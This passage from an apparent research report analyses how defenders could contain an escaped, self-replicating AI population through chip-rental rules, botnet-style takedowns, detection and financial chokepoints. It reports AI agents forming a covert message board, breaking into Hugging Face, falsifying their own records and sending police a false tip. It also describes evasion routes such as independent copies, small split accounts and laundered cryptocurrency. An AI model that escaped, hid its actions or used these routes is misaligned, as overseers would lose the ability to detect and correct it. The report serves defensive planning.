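Since then, most of the activity has concerned China. American export controls restrict where advanced chips may go, but the Commerce Department had not treated renting out access to a chip as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A company that could not legally import the chips could often still use them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for such access. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*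 (2026), a first version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and a new one passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and went to a Senate committee. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

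The department has meanwhile acted through its existing export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, covers data centres outside the United States that use American chip technology. These data centres need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They must also investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls them.

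Most small customers would fall outside the licensing requirement of the rule, which was not written with an escaped AI in mind. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance" at a data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. About 380 copies of Qwen3.5-122B could run below it even if they all claimed to be Chinese companies, and copies claiming to be from most other countries would not need a licence. The investigation of customers might still catch a few of them. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

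Some export licences carry their own identity conditions. The law firm Pillsbury describes conditions for chips bound for China and Macau that cover the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. The conditions also require identification of remote customers in listed countries, including Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The US government has dropped two broader schemes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule repealed it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Both schemes dealt more with chip sales than with the identity of the people who rent chips,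 though officials could have added conditions about renters' identity to the licences.

### Could anyone close the rental market?

If escaped AIs became a known problem, governments and providers could go much further than this. Participants in an online discussion of autonomous replication disagreed about how well stronger measures would work. One argued that it would be hard to stop an AI from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. They also thought that an AI with more labour would be easier to detect and shut down, so growth would tend to limit further growth.

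Another participant doubted that anyone could lock down legitimate computing so easily, since it would mean controlling the purchase and rental of ordinary servers with eight H100s, which many legitimate customers use. A third agreed that shutting down every copy would be hard, because many chips are untracked, many sellers ask few questions, and some countries would probably keep looser rules than others. A fourth wrote that they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check. Three of these servers can run 12 copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

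The participants were partly arguing about different goals. The third participant accepted that the world could shut escaped AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as controls on new chips improved. This fits the view that payment is easy to stop, if "stop" means keeping the number of escaped AIs small compared with the number of legitimate users. But even 1% of the current chip supply could hold about 220,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

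The case for easy control also rested on the expectation that a world able to agree on a large slowdown of AI development could agree to throttle escaped AIs. The doubter replied that this would reduce the risk without removing it, and guessed that capable AIs at large might make a serious slowdown effort 20% less likely to succeed. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for that number. An American proposal to verify the identities of foreign customers has been unfinished for more than two years, which is at least a reason to doubt that agreement would come quickly without an emergency.

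Smaller models have since strengthened the doubter's case. The exchange assumed that controls would apply to eight-chip servers, but Qwen3.6-27B needs only one H100 to run and copy itself. Controlling single chips would mean checking far more customers, most of them students, researchers and small companies. But the doubter estimated that a model with five terabytes of weights would need eight to twelve of those servers for one copy, which would cost about $4,500 to $6,800 a day at current prices. A provider that questioned only customers spending that much would have few to check.

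## Detection and takedown: the evidence from botnets

A cloud provider can close only its own customers' accounts. If an escaped AI spread across many providers and onto hijacked machines, police and companies would have to act together, as they do in botnet takedowns. Nobody has yet had to remove a large population of AI copies, so these takedowns are the closest precedent.

### The steps of a takedown

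To take down a botnet, someone first has to detect it, and researchers then map it. A court authorises action, and police seize the servers or domain names that control the infected devices. Owners and internet providers may then clean those devices, and police try to arrest the operators. The March 2026 operation against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets went through most of these steps.

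Detecting the botnets was easier than taking them down. Their operators rented out the hijacked devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working, so the attacks were obvious to their targets. Krebs on Security (2026) dates Aisuru to late 2024 and its first record-breaking attacks to mid-2025. In October 2025, Aisuru's devices were used to launch Kimwolf, a variant that spread faster because it could also reach devices inside home networks.

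Mapping the botnet took longer. Investigators need to know which servers send commands and roughly how many devices carry them out. The number of devices remained uncertain: *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that Aisuru had between one and four million. Akamai, one of the companies that helped, dates its involvement to late 2025, so the preparation took at least eleven weeks.

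On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers under warrant, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four botnets' combined size at more than three million devices and lists twenty companies and non-profit groups that helped.

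Seizing a control server stops infected devices from getting orders but leaves the malware on them. The Justice Department described its aim as disrupting the botnets' communications. It did not say what share of the three million devices it had cut off, or announce any plan to clean them. Another criminal can still take over a device that nobody cleans or patches.

### Size, age and return

The table compares the two largest botnets in that operation with Sality, a much older one that American and European authorities disrupted at the end of August 2026.

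| Botnet | Infected machines | Age at takedown | How the operator controlled it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf | more than 2 million | about 5 months | central servers | still active five months later |
| Aisuru | 1 to 4 million (2025 estimate) | about 15 months | central servers | new botnets target the same kinds of device |
| Sality | more than 15,000 | at least 23 years | peer-to-peer | operator unidentified and free |

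The two big botnets drew a response within months, while the small one lasted for more than two decades. This pattern would fit takedowns being a negative feedback, with larger populations provoking faster action. But three cases are too few to establish this, and the botnets differed in more than size. Aisuru and its relatives launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, including on the Defense Department's own network. Sality was quieter. In its last eight years or so it mainly redirected cryptocurrency payments, which the security company CrowdStrike estimates earned its operator at least $150,000 (Martin 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

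Authorities may therefore be responding to visible harm, which often but not always rises with the number of machines. They would probably treat an escaped AI that spread by attacking companies as they treated Kimwolf. They might treat one that rented servers and did freelance work as they treated Sality, at least until its size alone became a problem.

In early November 2026, Japan's National Police Agency and a group of security firms disrupted another botnet, XCPE. *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that it had more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries. The firms blame the device maker, Videostrong, for building in the malware. *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has banned the manufacturer. If the firms are right, the ban could do more lasting good than the takedown, because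 it reduces the supply of vulnerable devices and so lowers the ceiling in the growth equation.

### Botnets without a centre

Sality had no central server to seize, because its infected machines passed messages directly to one another. Each machine kept a list of well-connected machines to contact. CrowdStrike eventually put false entries into those lists, which cut the machines off from each other and from the operator. One of its researchers called the operation the most complex takedown the company had ever done. Police in several countries also seized domains that the machines could have used to fetch new malware.

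The operation seems to have reached nearly every machine still connected, but it took 23 years to happen. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is now working with internet providers to find and warn the owners. Martin notes that the operator may try to rebuild.

In both designs, a bot (an infected machine in a botnet) does nothing useful without orders, so defenders can disable it for as long as they keep it disconnected. An escaped AI might not share this weakness, because each copy runs its own model and can decide what to do next. If defenders cut a copy off from all the others, it would lose their help but could carry on earning money and making new copies.

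Some AI populations would be easier to cut off than that, such as copies that share one wallet or rely on a model hosted elsewhere, as most of the Toronto worm's replicas did. When many copies depend on the same thing, defenders can disable them all by removing it, much as they do with a botnet's control server. A more capable AI would presumably notice this risk and make its copies independent. Each copy would then need enough hardware to run a whole model, and the copies would lose some of the gains from cooperation.

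The age of the map matters more for independent copies too. A device that joined Kimwolf the day before the takedown took its orders from the same servers as all the others, so a list of servers stayed useful even while the botnet grew. A list of independent copies goes out of date as fast as they multiply. Suppose the population doubles every ten days, and defenders switch off every copy on a list that is D days old. The share of the population they remove is at most:

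2^(−D/10)

With a ten-day-old list, they remove half the copies, and with a 33-day-old list, a tenth. To remove 90%, they would need a complete list no more than about a day and a half old and permission to act on every machine on it. A warrant that names particular servers would be nearly useless by the time a court granted it, unless it let investigators add machines they found later.

### How long the effects last

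The effects of takedowns are usually short-lived. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites a historical study by Edwards and colleagues of internet providers whose networks hosted spamming activity. In that study, most takedowns had little effect left after six weeks, and those that included a seizure worked best in the long run.

Six weeks is about how long a population doubling every 12 or 13 days would take to recover from a 90% loss. This is only a rough comparison, because the study tracked spam, not the number of infected machines, and an operator can make up for lost spam by sending more from each surviving machine.

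*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) measured the effects of two waves of domain seizures against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The first wave cut visits to the seized domains by 80–90%, from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500 within two weeks, and visits were close to zero a year later. But many of the sites reopened under other domain names. The second wave cut traffic to these reopened sites by 70%, but traffic recovered in about two weeks.

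The takedowns permanently affected web addresses but had a much smaller effect on the business. The effect of the second wave also faded quickly, perhaps because operators who had already moved their sites once knew how to do it again. *Marked for Disruption* cites another author who expected takedowns to become harder and more expensive as criminals made their infrastructure more resilient.

The effect of the March 2026 takedown is less clear, because the number of very large attacks rose sharply before it fell. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from attack, counted 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of the year. It reports that 805 of these came in the second quarter, which leaves only 130 for the first. The takedown came twelve days before the first quarter ended, so attacks rose sixfold in the quarter that followed it. They fell to 251 in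 the third quarter, which Cloudflare points out coincided with the takedown earlier in the year, but this was still almost twice the first-quarter number.

The spring surge doesn't show that the takedown failed, because attack counts are a bad measure of how many machines a botnet has left. Much of the surge came from reflection attacks, according to Cloudflare's summary of the half-year. These bounce traffic off other people's servers to multiply it, so attackers can launch a large attack from relatively few devices. However, Cloudflare's third-quarter report describes new botnet variants, including two it calls Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. Attack traffic that Cloudflare classifies under Mirai, an old family of botnet malware, peaked in August.

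Competition explains some of the quick replacement. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was using, and Kimwolf's spread then slowed somewhat. Other botnets copied its methods and competed with it for the same devices. By the time police acted in March, rivals were ready to take over any devices Kimwolf lost.

### Shocks and rates

A takedown is a one-off shock. It lowers the number of copies, N, but leaves b and d as they were. The population then starts growing again at its old speed. The time it needs to recover is:

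recovery time = doubling time × log₂(1 / share left)

If a population that doubles every 10 days loses 90% of its copies, it needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to return to its old size, which takes about 33 days. The table gives the recovery time in days for other cases.

| Share removed | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
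| 90% | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 99% | 20 | 66 | 199 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 100 | 299 |

Removing 99% of the copies instead of 90% is probably far more than ten times as hard, because the last copies are the best hidden. It delays the population's recovery by another 33 days. Halving the population's growth rate would add the same delay.

The population that doubles every 10 days grows at about 6.9% a day, so a lasting rise of 6.9 percentage points in the removal rate, d, would permanently stop its growth. To get the same result with takedowns, defenders would have to remove 90% of the copies every 33 days, indefinitely. With a takedown every three months, the population would grow about 550-fold between takedowns and, after losing 90%, would still be 55 times as large as it was after the previous one. One such takedown a year has the same average effect as raising d by 0.6 percentage points.

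Lasting increases in d come from routine work by internet providers that warn or disconnect customers with infected devices, cloud companies that check accounts every day, and owners who install updates. The Aisuru botnet shows what happens without this work. In the autumn of 2025, the share of its attack traffic that came from addresses seen before rose from 43% to nearly 87% within ten days, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*. Many hijacked devices evidently stayed in the botnet from one day to the next.

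A takedown can temporarily weaken other limits on growth, because any negative feedback weakens when the population falls. In the earlier example, where a removal rate of 0.04 + 0.00001N held the population at 6,000, a 90% takedown would leave 600 copies and reduce the removal rate from 10% a day to 4.6%. The population would recover to 5,400 after about 73 days. In practice, the surviving copies would also find more idle machines and less competition for work.

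A single shock can end the growth in two ways. The first is to remove every copy. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.04, the descendants of one surviving copy die out 40% of the time, so a takedown that removed 9,999 of 10,000 copies would fail 60% of the time. If the AI were an open-weight model, even removing every copy might not last, since anyone with the public file could start again.

The other way depends on the copies needing each other. In the earlier example of cooperating copies, a population below about 400 shrinks by itself. If a takedown removed 90% of a population of 3,000, the remaining 300 would dwindle without further takedowns. Nobody knows whether a real population would have such a threshold. If it did, a takedown would work far better early on, because a population of 30,000 that lost 90% of its copies would still have 3,000, easily enough to survive.

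### What carries over to an AI

Some of the advantages defenders have against botnets would carry over to an escaped AI. Its copies would leave traces in bills, network logs and complaints from the people they attack, and more copies would leave more traces. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the AI-model platform, took roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance that none of them did would be about 17%.

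Moving the model also leaves a trace, at least between household devices. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers suggest that internet providers could quarantine customers whose devices send files as large as the model's.

An escaped AI also needs much better hardware than a botnet does. Shutting down one ordinary bot barely weakens a botnet, but switching off a server with eight H100s could remove four copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

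Police can arrest a botnet's operator, who is often the only person able to rebuild it, though the Kimwolf botnet kept running after an arrest. Arrests wouldn't work against an escaped AI, because it has no operator and every copy could rebuild after a takedown.

This would probably shorten recovery times. After police seize a botnet's servers, the botnet doesn't recover until somebody sets up new ones, and how long that takes depends on how much time, money and nerve the operator has left. Surviving copies of an AI could start replacing the lost ones within an hour and change whatever had given those away. The six-week figure from past botnets is therefore more likely to overestimate an AI's recovery time than to underestimate it.

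Getting legal authority may be the slowest part of a takedown. The March operation needed warrants in the United States and parallel action by two other countries, even though the botnets had few enough control servers to list. Shutting down independent copies of an AI on rented machines in thirty countries would require orders in all thirty, unless the providers enforced their terms of service or governments used emergency powers.

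### How long AI misbehaviour went unnoticed in 2026

Botnets get noticed because they attack people, so the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how quickly anyone would notice an AI doing something it shouldn't. However, none of those incidents involved an escaped AI. In each, the AI was running for its own developer, which could read the full record of what it had done.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer understood it | Delay |
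|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system | January | August | about 7 months |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates for the first two. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal service where they were not supposed to communicate. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in July didn't know about this message board or understand what the messages meant.

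By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. This finally drew attention, and the security team opened an incident the next day. Engineers removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, so they had in effect carried out a takedown without knowing it. The agents had a new board by 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuild as complete.

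That is a very fast return, but it came from new agents launched after OpenAI restarted its tests, not from survivors. The new agents found their own way to communicate. This suggests that removing a population achieves little if the conditions that produced it remain.

The second time, the agents were not detected quickly even though their numbers grew. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the new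 board appeared.

Once OpenAI knew, removal was fast because it owned the machines. It began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. With an escaped AI, the slow search for copies would only begin after the alert.

The other two delays are longer, and the events were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through tasks on randomly chosen websites when it reached a Philadelphia police page on unsolved murders and submitted an invented eyewitness account. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the email alerting police to the tip went to spam, so neither the police nor Anthropic knew of it until Anthropic found it in its test logs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended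 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the tip and similar cases as minimal.

A single false tip is much harder to find than a growing population, so 72 days would be a pessimistic guess for an escaped AI that was spreading. But the list contains only incidents that somebody eventually found, and no developer would have logs to search. If nobody noticed for 70 days, ten copies would become 1,280 if the population doubled every 10 days, or about 164,000 if it doubled every five.

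A more reassuring estimate comes from David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he concluded that the monitoring could easily miss any one bad action, but that a model would need many actions to achieve anything significant and would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks. OpenAI's eleven days in July fit that estimate but its 69 days from May do not, though Rein was assessing a different company and OpenAI's agents in May were mostly passing notes.

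Takedowns that take days or weeks can stop growth only if they remove the average copy before it has replaced itself, which means within 1/b days. That gives defenders about 24 days at the earnings calculated earlier for Opus 5.5 (b = 0.042), and less than six at those for Fable 5.2 (b = 0.175). A detection time of two weeks would end the first population but let the second keep growing. As the AI gets better at earning, defenders have to work faster to stop its growth.

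### AI on both sides

AI also speeds up the defenders. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, too many for people to read. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

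An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the January case because it didn't cover the transcripts that contained it. The false police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results of the much larger search. Anthropic considers the tip far less serious than a break-in, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But an automated search is limited by its coverage and its instructions, and a more capable reviewer doesn't fix either problem.

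Catching misbehaviour as it happens would help more than searching for it months later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, an automated filter that detects when a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works reliably, it shortens the delay in detection from months to seconds.

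For now, AI agents' ability to conceal themselves seems limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not sustain them against an active effort to shut them down. In tests at Anthropic for the same project, the company's best internal models did little better than chance at judging which ways of evading its monitoring would work.

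That was in the spring, and by July some of OpenAI's agents were trying to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not people, but a record that an AI can alter is still less useful to investigators. METR expected unauthorised deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

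The contest may also favour the AI more outside the companies. AI-assisted detection has done best where one organisation holds complete records and can search them freely. The traces of an escaped AI would be spread across thousands of internet providers, cloud companies and device owners, most of whom don't run anything like Anthropic's search and couldn't legally share all their data. Better concealment would help the AI everywhere it went, while better detection helps only where somebody has installed it and does little to speed up later steps, such as getting a court order in another country.

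## Financial chokepoints: earning, holding and spending money

Banks and payment companies could act against an escaped AI without finding any of its machines. A copy that rents its hardware has to receive money, hold it until the rent is due, and pay a seller of computing power. Several kinds of company can refuse to serve it at each stage.

| Stage | Who can block it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Banks, card networks, payment companies, freelance platforms | Refuse or close the account |
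| Holding | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Freeze the balance |
| Spending | Banks, card networks, sellers of computing power | Decline the payment or the customer |

Financial controls mainly limit copies of the AI that rent computers, since a copy on a hijacked machine may need no income. A cryptocurrency exchange is a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for its customers. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

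### What closing bank accounts did to spammers

The best evidence that financial chokepoints work comes from shops that advertised through spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. They identified the banks that took payment for 76 of the orders, and there were only 13. Three of those banks served the shops advertised in more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

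Spammers could quickly and cheaply replace almost everything they used except their accounts for taking card payments. A new domain name often cost less than a dollar, while a new payment account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers found no provider that would open one for a high-risk business in under five days.

That study measured how much the shops depended on a few banks, but it didn't close any accounts. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules, and companies whose products the shops were copying began to complain to the card networks about particular accounts. *Priceless* (2012) measured the results by following 40 sales programmes for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. The researchers completed 429 of the 676 orders they attempted and obtained records of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

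The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after a programme stopped using an account.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove programmes out of their banks, but most of them found another one. The share that stopped selling was nearly the same with complaints as without. (It isn't a clean comparison, since banks also closed accounts for reasons of their own.)

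Complaints worked much better when they were persistent. One software manufacturer went after every programme that sold pirated software and every new account those programmes opened. After complaints about software accounts, no further order succeeded in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 4 of 32 for medicines, where the campaign was less consistent. A member of an underground forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for this kind of software.

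The campaign was also cheap. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a programme that lost its bank could forfeit more than $1 million in revenue that the bank had withheld as security.

Some of the software sellers tried Bitcoin without success, probably because their customers were reluctant to use it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of a service that sold denial-of-service attacks. When the service lost access to PayPal and moved to Bitcoin, customers who had paid through regulated channels were unlikely to switch.

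### What closures would do to growth

Suppose a payment company closes the account of the copy in the earlier example, which costs $150 a day to run. The copy loses the $750 in the account and has no income for the five days it takes to open another. Running it for those days costs another $750, so each closure costs $1,500, as much as a new copy.

The table shows b, the number of new copies each copy makes per day, for different account lifetimes. It assumes that the copy has paid enough rent in advance to survive the gap.

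| Average life of an account | b at Opus 5.5's earnings | b at Fable 5.2's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No closures | 0.042 | 0.175 |
| 90 days | 0.029 | 0.156 |
| 30 days | 0.007 | 0.122 |
| 10 days | 0 | 0.050 |
| 5 days | 0 | 0 |

If accounts lasted 30 days, growth would fall by more than 80% at the lower earnings but by only 30% at the higher ones. To stop the better earners, payment companies would have to close each account within about six days, or within about nine if defenders also removed 4% of copies a day. Account closures, like rent, therefore limit more capable AIs considerably less.

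Banks can slow growth without closing accounts. According to McCoy and colleagues, banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. That would cut a new copy's initial daily surplus from $263 to $222 if it earned as much as Fable 5.2, and from $63 to $42 if it earned as much as Opus 5.5. This would affect a fast-growing population more than a stable one, because most of its accounts would be new.

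If banks and card networks shut the AI out completely, it could work only for clients willing to pay in cryptocurrency. To cover its costs, a copy with Fable 5.2's earnings would need those clients to supply at least 36% of its former income, and a copy with Opus 5.5's earnings would need at least 70%. The studies of customers' habits are old, and people who hire AI agents today may be more willing to pay in cryptocurrency than people who bought pirated software in 2011.

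The bigger doubt is whether anyone would complain about an escaped AI. The campaign against spam relied on companies that could show a shop was selling copies of their products. Two programmes selling software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that complained. An escaped AI that did acceptable freelance work under a false name would leave its clients satisfied, and nobody else would have an obvious reason to complain. A bank or platform would have to investigate who held the account instead of waiting for a complaint about what they sold.

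### Freezing stolen cryptocurrency

An AI that stole its money wouldn't need clients. The largest recent cryptocurrency thefts give some idea of how much it could keep, though people carried them out. American officials blame North Korea for the two biggest.

The thieves who robbed the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 took about $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the stablecoin issuer Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle, another issuer, froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

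By late November, $2.85 billion had been frozen, or about 45% of the stolen money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Getting the money back takes much longer than freezing it. On about 23 November, American prosecutors began proceedings to take over more than $1 billion of the frozen money, as Casiano (2026) reports in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*. A judge then has to decide who has a valid claim. The first money to return to Binance, 0.4% of what the thieves took, came on 2 December, when the issuer of a smaller stablecoin moved about $28 million out of a frozen wallet without the holder's consent, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

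Freezing stolen money would be enough to limit an AI's growth, though, even if the victim never recovers it, because a copy can't pay rent with frozen money.

Laundering the rest has taken more than a month so far. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that by 7 November the thieves had moved $175 million beyond the reach of stablecoin issuers but had not touched the stolen bitcoin or most of the ether. iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026) reports that by 28 November they had converted more than $600 million and had put $342 million through a mixing service, which pools many people's coins to hide where they came from. The two sums may overlap. On 22 November, Radar Digital had put the mixed total at $149 million, with $2.35 billion still in wallets linked to the theft. The mixed total therefore grew by about $32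 million a day over those six days. At that rate, mixing the $2.35 billion would take more than ten weeks.

The table compares the Binance theft with two others.

| Theft | Amount | Frozen | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | about $1.5 billion | less than a third | more than $1 billion |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $75 million (26%) | in progress when TRM Labs reported |
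| Binance, October 2026 | about $6.36 billion | $2.85 billion (45%) | more than $600 million converted in a month |

The Bybit row gives only an upper limit on the amount frozen, since the thieves laundered the rest. Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) said that the thieves had already converted some of the money and spread it over thousands of addresses. In another report, the cryptocurrency site COIN360 cites figures from the security firm CertiK showing that thieves in one major, unnamed case laundered 86% of the money within a month.

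Much of the laundering passes through very few services, as spam payments did. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* found that one conversion service handled the vast majority of the proceeds from both the Bybit and KelpDAO hacks, and that no operator was willing to freeze or reject transfers. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reports findings by the analytics firm Elliptic that one mixing service has handled nearly all the mixing of the Binance money and refuses to block it.

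Concentration alone doesn't make a chokepoint. The three banks in the spam study were vulnerable because Visa could fine them or cut them off if they ignored complaints. The conversion and mixing services don't need Visa's permission to operate, so stopping them would presumably take prosecutions or technical changes instead of a complaint.

Even a mostly successful freeze could leave an escaped AI with plenty of money. The $342 million that went through the mixing service would pay to run 10,000 of the $150-a-day copies for about seven and a half months. TRM Labs estimates that hackers stole more than $2.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Crowdfund Insider, *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*), which would pay to run about 49,000 copies for a year.

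According to Crowdfund Insider, the North Korean hackers increasingly relied on underground brokers in China to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Brokers add delay and take a share of the proceeds, and police can arrest them. But an AI whose main expense is computing power might not need ordinary money if it could find sellers who accepted cryptocurrency.

### Why large sums attract attention

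The response to the Binance theft was fast partly because the theft was so large. It drew in stablecoin issuers, analytics firms, the FBI, American prosecutors and a court in Abu Dhabi. The day the FBI announced it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, it also blamed North Korea for a quieter scheme that had stolen $400 million over 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about $730,000 a day, enough to run nearly 4,900 copies of an escaped AI. The two cases fit the pattern of small thefts going unnoticed for longer, but they don't prove it, because the FBI may have known about the quieter scheme for some time.

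An escaped AI's income would rise with its population. At Fable 5.2's earnings, ten copies would bring in about $4,100 a day and 10,000 copies about $4.1 million. If all of that went into one account, the bank would very likely investigate. If the bank looked closely at any account receiving more than $100,000 a day, the population would reach that threshold at about 240 copies. An investigation could then freeze every copy's money at once, which would be a strong negative feedback on growth.

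Bank scrutiny of large accounts would limit growth much less if each copy kept its own money. Ten thousand accounts that each received $413 a day would look like those of ten thousand ordinary freelancers, and none would come near the bank's threshold. Each account would stay the same size whether the population was ten or ten million, so scrutiny based on account size would no longer increase as the population grew. The chance that a bank closes any one account would still slow growth, but this drag would be constant.

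Splitting money doesn't hide it completely. According to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), Elliptic traced the money from the Binance theft through 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions within five days. It found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions. Investigators could trace the money because they knew which wallets the thieves had emptied and could follow public records from there, but honest earnings have no such starting point. A bank that identified one copy's account might find others that behaved alike, as a cloud provider might, but only among its own customers.

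Freezing also works best against a population that saves, such as one with a shared reserve of $50 million. If 10,000 copies each held $750 on average, freezing one account in ten would take $750,000, less than a fifth of the population's daily income. Closing accounts would hurt a population with such small balances more, because it stops future payments as well as taking the balance.

Copies of a very large model would still stand out to a bank, as they would to a cloud provider. Renting chips for a 5-trillion-parameter copy for ten days would cost nearly $23,000, compared with total costs of $1,500 for the $150-a-day copy over the same period.

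### What skill can't supply

A more capable AI would earn more and probably choose safer places to hold its money, but greater skill would not give it a legal identity. Banks open accounts for people and companies, and an AI is neither, which is why Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency. They also note that an agent with plenty of money can remain stuck if it needs an account that requires a verified identity.

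Holding cryptocurrency requires no proof of identity. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists opening accounts and sending money without registration among the technology's characteristic features. Stablecoin issuers can still freeze their own tokens. Bitcoin avoids that risk, but its price fluctuates, and a copy with ten days' rent in reserve could lose several days' worth in a bad week.

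The table gives a rough judgement for each stage.

| Stage | Does capability help? | Is legal identity needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving through banks or cards | Yes, by raising earnings | Yes |
| Receiving cryptocurrency | Yes, but clients must be willing to pay in it | No |
| Holding money in a bank or at an exchange | A little | Usually |
| Holding cryptocurrency in its own wallet | A little | No |
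| Paying for computing power | A little | Depends on the seller |

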